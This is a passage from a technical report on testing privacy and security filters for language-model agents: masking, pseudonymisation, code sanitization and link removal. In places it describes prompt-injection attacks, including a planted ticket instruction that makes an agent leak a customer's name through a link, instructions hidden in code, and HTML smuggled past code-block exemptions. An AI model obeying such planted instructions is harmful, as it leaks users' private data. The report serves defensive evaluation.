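A filter that ignored the policy and deleted propositions at random would remove the same share of sensitive and harmless propositions, so its security and utility scores would add up to about 100. The averages in the table add up to 120, 123 and 121. Rewriting is therefore barely better than masking at telling sensitive from harmless information, and mostly removes more of both. When the researchers fed texts to one small model piece by piece, much as an agent might receive them, security fell from 64.1% to 55.2% and utility rose from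 52.6% to 60.9%, so the sum again barely changed.

The checking model is accurate enough for differences of this size. It wrongly marked 1.45% of the propositions as missing from the unedited texts. It also marked propositions as inferable in 2.62% of the cases where the evidence for them was gone, possibly because it had memorized some of these well-known emails in training.

Neither score penalises invented content. In a separate check of GPT-4.1's rewrites, 150 of 4,460 statements (3.4%) had no support in the original. Some of these may be deliberate replacements, since the check also counts changing "Patti" to "Alice" as an invention.

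Both scores depend on the labels, and people disagree about what is sensitive. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) argue that whether information is sensitive depends on who holds it, why, and in what context. They compared 35 models on 200 documents with a score that treats ambiguous cases separately from clear errors. A company that tests its own filter can avoid some of this ambiguity by writing down its policy first, as Jeon and colleagues did.

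### Similarity scores and judges

Many evaluations measure how similar the edited text is to the original, which is quicker but can be misleading. Jeon and colleagues asked a model to rate the similarity of GPT-4.1's edits to the originals. One rewrite scored slightly higher than masking (80.2 against 77.5), although it kept only 55.1% of the harmless propositions and masking kept 82.0%. A fluent text can resemble the original in tone and purpose but lack many of its facts.

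The same caution applies to *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026), a system that replaces personal details with realistic invented ones, so that the user's name becomes, say, "Ashley Wise". These stand-ins scored 94.85% on an automatic similarity measure, against 81.59% for markers such as `[PERSON]`. The gap is unsurprising, since one name resembles another more than it resembles a marker in brackets. It doesn't show how many more tasks a model would complete with stand-ins than with markers.

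Another approach is to have a judge compare answers. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small model answered each request twice, once with the personal details and once without. The judge preferred the answer to the full request in 78% of 50 cases with personal data and 80% of 50 cases with secrets. A judge from a different company preferred it in 75% of 20 cases. The paper calls this loss modest, but a preference rate doesn't measure how much worse an answer was.

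The software should put the original details back before anyone grades the answer, because visible placeholders can bias a judge. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in its definition of utility loss, which is the quality of the answer the model would have given with the full text minus the quality of the restored answer. This is the paired comparison from the previous section, applied to the answer the user sees.

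### Answering questions from masked text

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, testing five models on eleven benchmarks with 6,210 test items in all. Their tool replaced each detected name, place, product or amount with a type and a number, so every "London" in a text became `<LOC>-1` and every "Berlin" became `<LOC>-2`. After the model answered, the software restored the originals and graded the result.

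The table shows seven of the eleven benchmarks. The last column gives the range across the five models, and negative numbers are losses.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average number of masked items | Change in score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Answering from supplied documents | 79 | −47 to −22 |
| MMLU-PRO | Academic and professional knowledge | 7 | −10 to −3 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 3 | −7 to −3 |
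| IFEval | Following instructions | 1 | −5 to −1 |
| ARC | School science | 1 | −5 to +2 |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 67 | −3 to +2 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 13 | −1 to +8 |

On the other four benchmarks, no model lost more than 5 points. Most benchmarks had about 500 questions. If masking changes the results on 6% of the questions in a benchmark that size, the 95% interval is about 2 points either way, so the smallest changes in the table may be noise.

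The loss on RGB is far too large to be noise, and in each of the five models it accounts for more than half of the total loss over all eleven benchmarks. Masking probably hurts RGB because what the model already knows about the people and places helps it combine facts from several documents and ignore irrelevant ones. In a reasoning puzzle, a name mainly has to distinguish one person from another, and a numbered placeholder does that just as well. The number of masked items does not explain the loss on RGB, since MUSR has nearly as many and lost almost nothing, and Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of items and the loss.

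Some failures come from detection errors, and others from the masking itself. In one science question about when a solar eclipse occurs, the tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with placeholders, and the model chose a wrong answer. This was a false positive, since neither is personal data, and a better detector would have prevented it. In another question, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, but with both amounts masked, the model concluded that it had lost value. Numbered placeholders show that two amounts differ but not which is larger, so even a perfect detector would have caused this error if the policy covers amounts.

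Some gains are not meaningful either. In one medical question, the tool masked three of the four answer options. The model tentatively chose the only visible option, and the grader gave it full marks, although the answer key lists a different option. Finding such errors requires reading a sample of the changed answers, including both gains and losses.

TruthfulQA is the only benchmark where most models improved. Four models' scores rose by 1 to 8 points, while GPT-4o mini's slipped from 0.61 to 0.60. Deußer and colleagues suggest that a familiar name can trigger a false association, which a placeholder prevents. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, and masking also caused failures on this benchmark. One model gave the right answer when asked which country in Europe had the most Nobel laureates in science, but when `<LOC>-4` replaced "Europe", it answered with a made-up placeholder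 for a country name.

The paper also concludes that masking lowers scores more for more capable models. Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average, while Teuken-7B, the weakest model, lost 2.3. But a weak model has fewer points to lose: Teuken-7B scored zero on ARC even with the original text, so masking could not lower that score. Each model lost between 8% and 11% of its own average score, which is weak evidence that capability makes much difference. All five models date from 2024, so the losses may be larger or smaller for current models.

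### Comparing replacement techniques

Deußer and colleagues then compared five ways of replacing the same details, using GPT-4o mini on MedQA, MUSR and RGB:

| Technique | "London" becomes | Can the model tell two cities apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | `<LOC>-1` | Yes |
| Randomisation | `Xj92Lp` | Yes |
| Partial masking | `Lo****` | Usually |
| Generalisation | `[CITY]` | No |
| Plain redaction | `[REDACTED]` | No |

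On MUSR, the model scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with pseudonymisation, 0.58 with generalisation and 0.52 with plain redaction. The same model scored 0.70 with the original text in the main experiment, so the 3-point drop with pseudonymisation means little, but the drops of 15 and 21 points are substantial. Generalisation and plain redaction did worst overall. They also prevent the software from restoring the originals, because one marker may stand for several names, so some of their measured loss comes from answers the grader could not match to the answer key. Randomisation and partial masking did about as well as pseudonymisation or slightly worse, except that partial masking lost a lot on RGB.

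Telling the model about the masking, in either a short or a long notice at the start of the prompt, did not consistently improve the scores. Both notices still asked for the most accurate answer possible. Allowing the answer "cannot be determined" helped agents with faulty tool results and might reduce wrong answers here too, but it would not restore the missing information.

Results for agent memory are similar. Chen and colleagues tested three memory systems, which save facts about a user in one conversation for use in later ones. The systems lost at most 1.6% of their utility when details were replaced with placeholders such as `<EMAIL_1>`, which show the type of detail hidden and can be turned back into the original on the user's device. They lost more with placeholders that didn't show the type, and the most with asterisks, which can't be reversed.

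A typed placeholder is enough when the model only has to repeat a detail, but not when its advice depends on that detail. An assistant can write "I'll send it to `<EMAIL_1>`" without knowing the address, but it can't suggest a safe restaurant to someone whose allergy appears as `<HEALTH_1>`. *DP-MemView* (2026) tested personalised answers and found that typed placeholders protected privacy well but removed the information the answers were supposed to draw on.

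With realistic stand-ins, the model may act on the invented details. If a user asks for restaurants near home and the filter substitutes an address in another city, the model will recommend restaurants in the wrong city. Jathanna's system handles such requests separately and shifts the house number by only 2 to 8. Failures are also harder to spot, because a reader who would notice `[PERSON_1]` in a finished letter may not notice an invented name such as Ashley Wise.

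### Do stronger models need fewer details?

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about capable models. They searched for the smallest amount of personal information with which a model could still do its task. The study covered nine models and 533 prompts, some of them real requests to chatbots and some medical or legal exam questions. The search works as follows:

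1. Detect the sensitive details in the prompt.
2. Hide each detail on its own, and then replace it with a vaguer description, such as "a city in the US" for New York. If the answer becomes unacceptable both times, keep the detail.
3. Hide as many of the remaining details as possible at once.
4. If the answer is unacceptable, reveal a little more and try again, starting with the versions that give away least.
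5. Stop at the first version that produces an acceptable answer.

For the chatbot requests, a judge compared each answer with the model's answer to the full prompt. For the exam questions, the model had to answer correctly five times out of five. The table shows results for four of the nine models, as shares of the detected sensitive details, not of the whole prompt.

| Model | Requests: hidden | Requests: made vaguer | Requests: kept | Exam questions: hidden |
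|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 could do without far more details than Qwen2.5-0.5B, but most of that gap is between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models. The 7B model, itself small, came within 16 points of GPT-5 and did better than a 32-billion-parameter model from another company, which reached 60.4%. The study is strong evidence that a very small model handles missing details badly, but much weaker evidence that models handle them steadily better as capability increases.

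The apparent conflict may arise because Deußer and colleagues masked everything their tool detected, while Zhou and colleagues chose what to hide so that each task stayed solvable. In an example from the slides for Zhou and colleagues' study, a user asks for an itinerary for San Francisco and Yosemite and mentions flying from Houston on certain dates. When Zhou and colleagues hid either destination, the model asked for more information. The version that passed named Yosemite, described San Francisco and Houston in vaguer terms, and left out the state and both dates. Masking every detected detail would have hidden the destinations too, and the task would have failed.

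A rough calculation suggests that such failures would be common. For GPT-5, 14.3% of the details in the chatbot requests had to stay in some form, and every request contained at least three details. If the necessary details were spread at random, 37% of requests with three details would contain at least one and could fail under blanket masking. The true share is probably lower, because necessary details are likely to cluster in certain requests.

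On the exam questions, however, choosing carefully which details to mask makes little difference. GPT-5 needed only about 3% of the details in the medical and legal questions, so masking all of them would have spoiled few answers. That fits the 3-to-7-point loss that Deußer and colleagues measured with blanket masking. Both studies used MedQA, but the comparison is imperfect because Zhou and colleagues used only questions that all nine models reliably answered correctly, and Deußer and colleagues' tool also masked product names, including some of the answer options.

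The technique does not explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues call the details "redacted", but they replaced them with numbered placeholders such as `[GEOLOCATION1]` and restored the originals in answers to the chatbot requests. This is close to the pseudonymisation that did best in the other study, so their 85.7% is not evidence for plain redaction.

The explanation therefore holds for open requests, where the task often depends on one or two details, but hardly for exam questions. Much of the remaining conflict arises because one study measures how many points a model loses when everything is masked, while the other measures how many details it can do without. A stronger model can lose more points and still need fewer details. A decisive test would apply both blanket and selective masking to the same prompts and models.

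The search shows what is possible in principle, but no filter could choose details this way in practice. Checking whether an answer is still acceptable requires the model's answer to the full prompt, so the filter would have to send the model the private details first. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to choose in a single step, without trying out any answers, most choices revealed more than necessary. The models tended to make details vaguer when they could have hidden them, and some choices hid too much for the task to succeed.

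### Getting the originals back

Pseudonymisation only works if the placeholders survive the *round trip*. The model has to use them in its answer, and software on the user's machine then replaces them with the originals it has stored.

In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) measured how often software could replace the placeholders in a model's answer with the original details. Two small models each wrote a summary and a reply letter for each of 190 UK English and 190 Russian documents, including contracts, business letters and medical summaries. In English, the software restored at least 99% of the placeholders, and only one placeholder failed across 760 answers. In Russian, with the weaker model, it restored 98.9% of all placeholders but only 94.6% of those for names.

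Names are harder in Russian because their endings change with their role in the sentence, so the software has to choose the right form as well as the right person. Of the 289 failures across both languages, 199 were names that the software had stored correctly but restored wrongly, often with a plural surname, such as "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov". In another 82 cases, it had stored the name wrongly. The other 8 were errors in the evaluation program. Earlier versions of that program accepted the plural forms and would have counted 99.8% to 99.9% of the Russian placeholders as correctly restored.

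About a quarter of the Russian answers had at least one wrong name, even with an error rate of only 1.1% per placeholder. Each answer contains dozens of placeholders, so small error rates add up. Someone who sends those letters to clients would have to check every one.

The restoration rate also leaves out several kinds of damage. In the invented examples below, the web shop's agent writes to Dana Reyes, whose name the filter has replaced with `[PERSON_1]`:

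| Fault | Line in the finished letter | Counted in the restoration rate? |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out the placeholder | "Dear customer" | No |
| The model damages the placeholder | "Dear [PERSON_1," | Yes, unless the software recognises the damaged form |
| The model invents a placeholder | "[ORG_2] has corrected your invoice" | No |
| Two people share a placeholder | "Dana Reyes will refund Dana Reyes" | No |

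All four faults occurred in Beskorovainyi's work. Using one older tool with that tool's own instructions, a model used no placeholders in 25 of 40 answers and instead described the details in words or omitted them. Such answers have nothing to restore, so they can't lower the restoration rate, but a letter that names nobody may be useless. Some models dropped brackets, which Beskorovainyi solved by making the restoring software more tolerant. One of the two models invented 85 placeholders in its Russian answers and 21 in its English ones, while the other invented none. Most of the saved examples of these were `[ORG_2]` in replies to certificates, where the model referred to an organisation that the document did not name. Software can't restore an invented placeholder because it doesn't stand for any detail in the original document.

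The most dangerous fault is giving two people the same placeholder. An early version of the software did this to a landlord and a tenant with the same surname, which merged them into one party to the contract. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a leak because a user is unlikely to notice it. A test can catch it by checking that each restored name refers to the right person, not just that it appears somewhere in the answer.

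All the documents were synthetic, and Beskorovainyi built both the software and the test. Larger models may handle placeholders better. The results are still useful as a list of what to check, especially for languages where names change form.

### A support assistant that improved after masking

Masking can also improve the quality of a model's work, and the TruthfulQA scores were a tentative sign of this. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) gives an example from a Romanian government agency that finances rural development. The agency's technical support team uses an assistant that searches 15,073 resolved tickets and drafts database corrections for a technician to check and run. To protect the people named in the tickets, the team replaced user names, tax numbers and project codes with placeholders that show the type of information removed. One pass made 64,701 replacements in 81% of the tickets.

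The team tested the assistant on 21 realistic questions with 27 automatic checks. It passed 20 checks before identifiers in old tickets were masked and 23 afterwards. The newly passed checks concerned drafting database commands. Before the masking, the assistant sometimes copied identifiers from an earlier case into a new correction, which could have changed the wrong person's record. With placeholders in the old tickets, it wrote a template with `WHERE id = <id>` and left the technician to fill in the right number.

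Three more passes are weak evidence on their own. If only those three results changed, a split that uneven would occur by chance 25% of the time. A configuration error also cut off the beginning of long prompts in both runs. But the mechanism is visible in the assistant's answers, and it makes sense. The hidden details belonged to old cases, so a new task never needed them, and reusing them could only make the answer worse. After the team fixed the configuration and several other faults, the assistant passed all 27 checks with the masked tickets.

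In the same project, masking damaged about 3,000 passages before anyone noticed. The software collected user names automatically from the tickets, and it added two common Romanian words to its list because they appeared in log files where a user name might be. It masked both words throughout the collection for eleven days, until someone saw the result in a retrieved text. The team now rejects any supposed user name that appears in more than 1,000 tickets.

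## Testing whether edited code still works

Changing a single character in code can break the syntax, point a program at a folder that doesn't exist, invalidate an access key or make a test fail. Ordinary text is less fragile, since people can usually follow a sentence with one word masked.

GitHub's agent product had a fault of this kind in early 2026. Its filter looks for HTML tags, which are enclosed in angle brackets, but several programming languages use the same brackets to state what type of value something holds. The filter therefore turned the C++ line `std::vector<int> v;`, which creates a list of whole numbers, into `std::vector(int) v;`, which doesn't compile. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, wrote a fix that leaves the brackets alone inside code (*Preserve angle brackets in code blocks and inline code spans during sanitization*, 2026).

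The same confusion can affect what an agent reads. The developer blackwell-systems found that software for passing GitHub issues to agents deleted such tags, so `mut_raw_ptr<int>` reached the agent as `mut_raw_ptr`. *fix*, by the developer lawrence3699, describes the same loss in C++, Rust and Java code. The remaining text looks like ordinary code, with little to indicate that a type is missing.

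### Five checks, from cheap to telling

The simplest test is to run the filter over a copy of code that is known to work, then put the original and the filtered copy through the same checks. This doesn't involve running a model, so the results barely vary between runs and testing thousands of files is inexpensive. If the filter also edits what the agent reads, the test has to include the agent, and the evaluator again has to repeat the runs.

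| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference | Every character the filter changed | Whether the change matters |
| Parsing | Broken syntax | Wrong names, paths and values in correct syntax |
| Compiling or static analysis | Undefined names and mismatched types | The contents of strings, such as paths and keys |
| Running the tests | Wrong results in the cases the tests cover | Untested cases, and real settings that the tests replace with their own |
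| Behaviour in use | Failures with the real files, services and settings | Situations that don't arise during the trial |

Computing the *exact difference* requires a copy of the text from before the filter acted, which not every pipeline keeps. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) treats edits to an agent's output as irreversible and does not preserve the original, although it requires a log of removed links. The comparison therefore has to happen inside the pipeline. The saved originals may contain real secrets, so they need restricted access.

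*Parsing* checks that code follows the grammar of its language, without running it. *Compiling* translates code into a form the computer can run, and it catches more errors in some languages than in others. In Python it checks little more than syntax, so a wrong variable name causes an error only when the program reaches that line. *Static analysis* tools can find many such names without running the program. Java's compiler is stricter than Python's, but if a filter cuts `List<String>` to `List`, the program may still compile with only a warning.

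A filter may edit a test along with the code it checks, so the test can pass even when the code is broken. Suppose a function sends invoices to `billing@example.com` and a test checks for that address. If the filter replaces the address with `[EMAIL]` in both places, the two still match and the test passes, but no invoice arrives. Running the original tests against the edited code avoids this.

For each check, the useful figure is the share of files that passed before the edit and fail after it.

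### A secret called "prod"

GitHub Actions, the automation service that GitHub's agents run on, masks secrets by matching text. Once a project registers a password or key, the service replaces that string with `***` wherever it appears in the logs. It also stops jobs from passing each other any value that contains a registered secret. This works well for a long random key, which is very unlikely to appear by accident, but a short or ordinary word can also match unrelated text.

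Suppose someone at the web shop has registered `prod`, the name of the shop's live system, as a secret. Masking the log doesn't affect the deployment itself, which still uses the real values. But an agent that reads the log to fix a problem may copy a masked path into a settings file. A filter that applies the same rule to the agent's output, as GitHub's removal of secrets might, could do the damage directly. Here is what the rule does to four lines:

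| Original | After masking | First check to show the damage |
|---|---|---|
| `environment: prod` | `environment: ***` | Parsing |
| `import products` | `import ***ucts` | Parsing |
| `config_dir: /srv/prod/config` | `config_dir: /srv/***/config` | Behaviour in use |
| `# reproduce with order 1042` | `# re***uce with order 1042` | None, because the program ignores comments |

The settings file is in YAML, where an asterisk at the start of a value marks a reference to another part of the file, so `environment: ***` is an error. In the path, the asterisks come later in the value and are ordinary characters, so the file parses. The path is still a string, which is the type the program requires. If the shop's tests use their own temporary folder, they pass too. The deployment then fails because it can't find a folder called `***`.

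Edited code can run without errors but do more than the programmer intended, which is harder to notice than a failed deployment. For example, `rm -r /srv/prod/cache` deletes the live system's cache. If a filter replaces `prod` with `***`, the command deletes the cache of every system under `/srv`, because an asterisk in a shell script stands for any name.

How often such coincidences occur depends mainly on the length of the secret. For a random secret of *k* characters drawn from an alphabet of *a*, the expected number of chance matches in *n* characters of text is about:

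expected matches = *n* / *a*<sup>*k*</sup>

In a project with a million characters, a random secret of four lowercase letters or digits would match about 0.6 times on average, and one of 20 characters would match practically never. Real words match far more often than random strings of the same length. A web shop's code, for example, will contain `products` many times. Before turning masking on, a company can search its code for every registered secret and count the matches. Any secret that also appears as ordinary text needs a longer replacement or shouldn't be on the list.

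*Agent Chat Bug* describes a similar case on Retool, a platform for building internal business software. A user, klautier, reported that part of the text an agent's tool returned was missing, apparently because it matched a stored secret. klautier told a Retool employee that the text did match, but only by coincidence, and was not secret. The employee confirmed that the platform automatically removes all secrets from anything its agent system returns. The matching rule had worked as designed, so the filter would have passed a test that only checked whether it found strings that matched stored secrets.

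### Edits inside suggestions that users commit

On GitHub, a reviewer can use a *suggestion block* to propose an exact replacement for a line. If the change's author clicks "Commit suggestion", GitHub writes the contents of the block into the file, character for character. Any edits a filter has made to the block therefore go into the file when the author accepts the suggestion.

A link filter broke a suggested edit at the software company Elastic, where an agent running on GitHub's product reviews changes to the documentation. The agent suggested a line containing a link to another page of Elastic's documentation. These internal links don't begin with an ordinary web address, and some look as if they use an unknown protocol. The filter replaced the link's target, leaving `((reference/redacted)` in the suggested line. Committing the suggestion would have put a broken link in the documentation.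 GitHub lets projects list the websites their agents may link to, but that setting didn't help because the link contained no website name.

Another part of the filter also damaged Elastic's suggestions. Elastic writes product names as codes in double curly braces, such as `{{fleet-server}}`, which its publishing software replaces with the names. The filter put backslashes before the opening braces. This is a sensible precaution in a comment, where the braces might trigger another program, but in a suggestion the backslashes would become part of the file, and the publishing software would no longer recognise the code.

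The agent could not have repaired either fault, because the filter edits the text in a separate job after the agent has submitted it. By contrast, GitHub enforces limits such as the number of links while the agent is still working, with error messages that include instructions for correcting the problem.

The bug report about the link proposed three remedies:

- leave code blocks alone, especially suggestion blocks
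- let projects approve their own types of link
- document whether a project can allow all addresses

Meanwhile, Elastic worked on a remedy in its own repository. Copilot's March fix had not covered this case, because it protected angle brackets in code but still removed links everywhere. GitHub's October 2026 specification forbids any sanitising of code blocks. GitHub's user manual, *Safe Outputs*, mentions workflows that allow web addresses in code, so the first remedy now seems to exist at least as an option.

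Exempting code from the filter creates a security risk. During the review of Copilot's correction, a GitHub developer warned that programs can differ in where they end a code block. An attacker could exploit that difference to make the filter treat dangerous HTML as code when the page displaying it does not. Copilot's correction therefore filters everything if it can't tell where the code is. An automated review also found that the correction missed code blocks inside quotations and lists, so the filter would still damage some code. A link that is inactive inside a suggestion block starts working once someone commits the suggestion, so the exemption relies on that person to check the link.

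A test of suggestions should therefore apply them and build the result. The testing of *Proposed fix*, a correction to a similar product for Microsoft's Azure DevOps, covered most of this. All 77 of its automated tests passed, including five new ones. The developers then posted suggestions to real code reviews, including one that had gone wrong in production, and confirmed that the angle brackets survived and that users could apply the suggestions with one click.

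### Harmless code that filters block

A filter can also reject code entirely. In Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks compared the filters on three cloud platforms, which it did not name. The team sent 1,000 harmless prompts to each platform, with every filter at its strictest setting. The tests ended before 10 March 2025. These are the prompts that the input filters blocked:

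| Platform | Code review | Mathematics | General knowledge | Images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 25 | 95 | 6 | 5 | 131 |

One of the blocked prompts was a Python script that turns complex data into two- or three-dimensional charts. Unit 42 suggests the filters misclassify certain keywords or formats in code as an attack.

Unit 42 doesn't state how many of the 1,000 prompts were about code, so the table gives no false-positive rate for code. The results still suggest that filters are more likely to wrongly block code than most other text. All six of Platform 2's errors were on code, and the probability of that happening by chance would be under 2% if half of the prompts had been about code. Platform 3, however, blocked more mathematics than code.

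In the 2026 study of guard models described earlier, one guard blocked about half of the harmless coding items and another blocked none. Because the results differ so much, a company can't assume a typical blocking rate for code and has to test the filter it plans to use.

### Editing code more safely

A filter that knows the structure of code can avoid much of this damage. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, built one to protect coding models from instructions hidden in code they read. It converts the code into a *syntax tree*, which labels each part as a comment, a string, a name or a block of statements. It then looks for suspicious parts in three stages:

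1. Search for known attack phrases, odd characters and prominent code that has little connection to the rest of the program.
2. Use a small language model to find text that is unusually improbable.
3. Replace each remaining suspicious part and see how much the small model's prediction changes.

The last stage can catch an attack that looks like normal code, but it may also produce false positives. A model can infer what a function does from a well-chosen name, so replacing the name may change the model's prediction considerably even if nobody has tampered with the code.

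By default, the filter edits only the copy that the model reads, so a mistake can't directly break the project. It also has a stricter mode that follows these rules:

| Part of the code | Permitted edit |
|---|---|
| Comment | Remove it |
| String | Replace it with a neutral value of the same type |
| Name | Replace it with a new name everywhere in its *scope*, the part of the program where it applies |
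| Block of statements | Remove it only if analysis shows that it can never run |

The filter then parses the edited code again and rejects any edit that breaks the syntax. These rules would have prevented `import ***ucts`, but not the damage to the path. Code with a neutral string in place of `/srv/prod/config` still parses, but the string doesn't point to a real location.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect on harmless code with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. The share of programs that compiled did not change on either, but the share of MBPP tasks solved at the first attempt fell from 96.11% to 89.88%. These percentages match 247 and 231 tasks out of 257, the size of a commonly used version of the MBPP test set. That would be a net loss of 16 tasks.

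The paper doesn't state how many tasks the filter broke or fixed. If there were 257 tasks, then 10 failed without the filter and 26 failed with it, so the filter fixed at most 10 and broke at most 26. Even if it broke 26 and fixed 10, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the loss is probably real.

The unchanged compile rate understates the damage, because the output of a filter that rejects edits with broken syntax will almost necessarily pass Python's compile check. On RepoBench, a test of code completion in larger projects, exact matches with the expected text fell while a looser measure of similarity stayed high. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to changes in the wording of the code. Exact match overstates the damage, since renaming a variable throughout a program changes the text without changing what the program does.

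In return for this loss, the filter reduced the success rate of attacks on three commercial models from between 18% and 27% to between 5% and 9%. However, it does not fully handle projects with many files. If it renames a function in one file but not in another that uses it, both files can parse correctly, but the program will fail.

Jiang, Araújo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) worked on a larger scale in *Generative Data Refinement*. They had a language model replace personal data in 1.2 million lines of code from 479 open-source projects, so that the code could serve as training data, and compared the edits with line-by-line labels from human experts. Many of the model's false positives were harmless because it only replaced one placeholder with another. Some were actually personal data that the experts had missed. The model also replaced some variable names, which can break a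 program, but the researchers describe this as relatively rare and note that static analysis can find such errors in many languages.

The comparison also shows why it matters whether detection in code is measured by project or by line. A commercial detector flagged many projects that the experts considered clean, and it often disagreed with them about which lines contained personal data. Discarding every flagged project would lose a lot of harmless code, while editing only the flagged lines would leave much of the personal data in place.

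GitHub lets agents put values that must stay unchanged, such as the identifier of the last version an agent reviewed, in a separate data field that bypasses text filters entirely. The project can specify the allowed fields and their types. The software checks the values against this list and attaches them to the agent's comment as a code block. This suits identifiers and scores, but not suggested code changes.

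None of these studies masked names and secrets throughout a real project and compared its test results before and after. Cheng and colleagues tested their filter on short tasks, and the DeepMind team compared edits with labels rather than running the projects' tests. In *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, the filter masked only the agent's rare questions to another model. The 6-point loss on MBPP is the closest these studies come to measuring the harm from editing code, and it comes from a filter designed to keep code intact. A filter that replaces strings without parsing the code could easily do more damage.

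## Testing whether citations, links and quotations survive

The link filter that damaged Elastic's code suggestions works mainly on ordinary text. A missing link rarely breaks anything there, but it can leave readers unable to check what an agent wrote. Filters remove references in three main ways:

- A link filter deletes an address because its domain, the part that names the website, isn't on an approved list.
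- A filter for personal data masks the names of a source's authors.
- A copyright filter stops the answer because a quotation matches published text.

### Four measures

An evaluator can start with reports whose references someone has already checked, and compare each report before and after filtering. The comparison should count only references that support the claim and disclose nothing private, since removing an invented or malicious link doesn't make the report less useful.

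link survival = sound links left intact / all sound links

identifiable references = references a reader can still find / all sound references

quotation survival = quotations still correct word for word / all correct quotations

checkable claims = claims with a source a reader can still find / claims that had one before

Removing an author's name can do very different amounts of damage to a citation, depending on what else the citation includes. If a filter turns "Bhowmik (2026), *The Price of Safety*" into "[PERSON_1] (2026), *The Price of Safety*", a reader can still find the paper by its title. If the report cited it only as "Bhowmik (2026)", the reader has only the year to go on.

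Suppose the web shop asks its agent for the sales tax rates in ten countries. The report makes one claim per country and supports them with 20 bare links, of which the filter removes five:

| Claims | Links for each claim | Links removed in total | Claims still checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **10** | **20 in total** | **5** | **6** |

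Link survival is 15/20, or 75%. But four of the report's ten claims (40%) relied only on the removed links, so readers can no longer check those claims.

If the filter had removed five links at random, only about one claim would have lost all its sources on average. But a list of approved domains doesn't remove links at random. A large country's tax rate appears on many sites, some of them well known, while a small country's may appear only on the site of its own tax authority, which isn't on the list. The claims with the fewest sources are therefore likely to be affected most. If the text gave each page's title and publisher, readers could search for the page without the link.

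### Why filters remove links

A web address can carry data to the site it points to. An attacker could plant an instruction in a support ticket that makes the web shop's agent write a link such as `attacker.example/log?customer=dana.reyes`. When a browser requests that address, the attacker's server can record it, including Dana's name. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that this can happen without a click, because software may load an embedded image or a link preview in the background.

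Other companies give the same reason for their filters. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a setting that turns off all images and clickable links in agents built with Copilot Studio. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that from 8 September 2025, administrators had to approve every external address that Salesforce's agents produce or call. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains that an administrator who has connected Google Drive must also add its address to the trusted list, because the agent removes links by default.

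Sometimes a link is the user's only way to get an agent's output. *Copilot Agent "An external link was removed to protect your privacy" Error* (Rohit_Maradapa, 2025) describes an agent that was supposed to produce a report as a Word document. The user got the message in the title instead of a download, although the same prompts and files worked in the ordinary chat. Nobody replied to the post, so the cause is uncertain. But if a filter removed the download link, that one edit left the user without the document.

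### GitHub's "(redacted)" links

GitHub's agent product replaces links outside the approved domains with `(redacted)`. By default, it approves only GitHub's own domains. The recommended list adds developer tools and some technical infrastructure, but it has no category for journals, newspapers or public authorities. An agent that writes research reports would lose most of its links unless the project added those sites.

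The same list applies to the issues and other text that the agent reads. If a bug report links to an unapproved site, the agent never sees the address and can't cite it. Comparing only the agent's report before and after filtering would miss this loss.

Counting the markers isn't reliable either, because the documentation is inconsistent. In the user manual, the marker is `(redacted)`. In the specification, it is `[URL redacted: unauthorized domain]`, and the link's visible text is kept. Comparing the output with the original text works in both cases. GitHub requires a log of removed links, which lets a project count removals by domain but doesn't show which claims depended on those links.

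Projects can also have the filter turn references to issues in other projects, such as `owner/repo#456`, into plain text. The link no longer works, but readers can still find the issue, so link survival falls while the share of identifiable references stays the same.

An early loss occurred on 28 October 2025, when an agent in the project that develops the product published GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Audit Report* (2025). The report covered 127 automated runs from the previous 24 hours, and a reader asked why its reference links had been redacted. The audit gave a success rate of 75.6% for the runs, but this figure can't be used to detect the problem, because a run that publishes a report without its links would normally count as a success.

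A week later, GitHub (2025) corrected a fault that had made the filter remove some of GitHub's own addresses. The filter had relied on a fixed list of allowed addresses, which omitted those of GitHub's API, its raw files, and companies that run GitHub on their own servers. The corrected filter works out these addresses from the settings of the server it runs on and adds them to the list. The fault may explain the missing links in the audit, since a report about runs on GitHub would mostly link to GitHub.

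Before turning on a filter, a project can find many such gaps by checking which domains in its past reports the list would block.

### Checking the address or its origin instead

OpenAI sees two problems with lists of approved domains. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on an approved site and end on an attacker's. A strict list also causes frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

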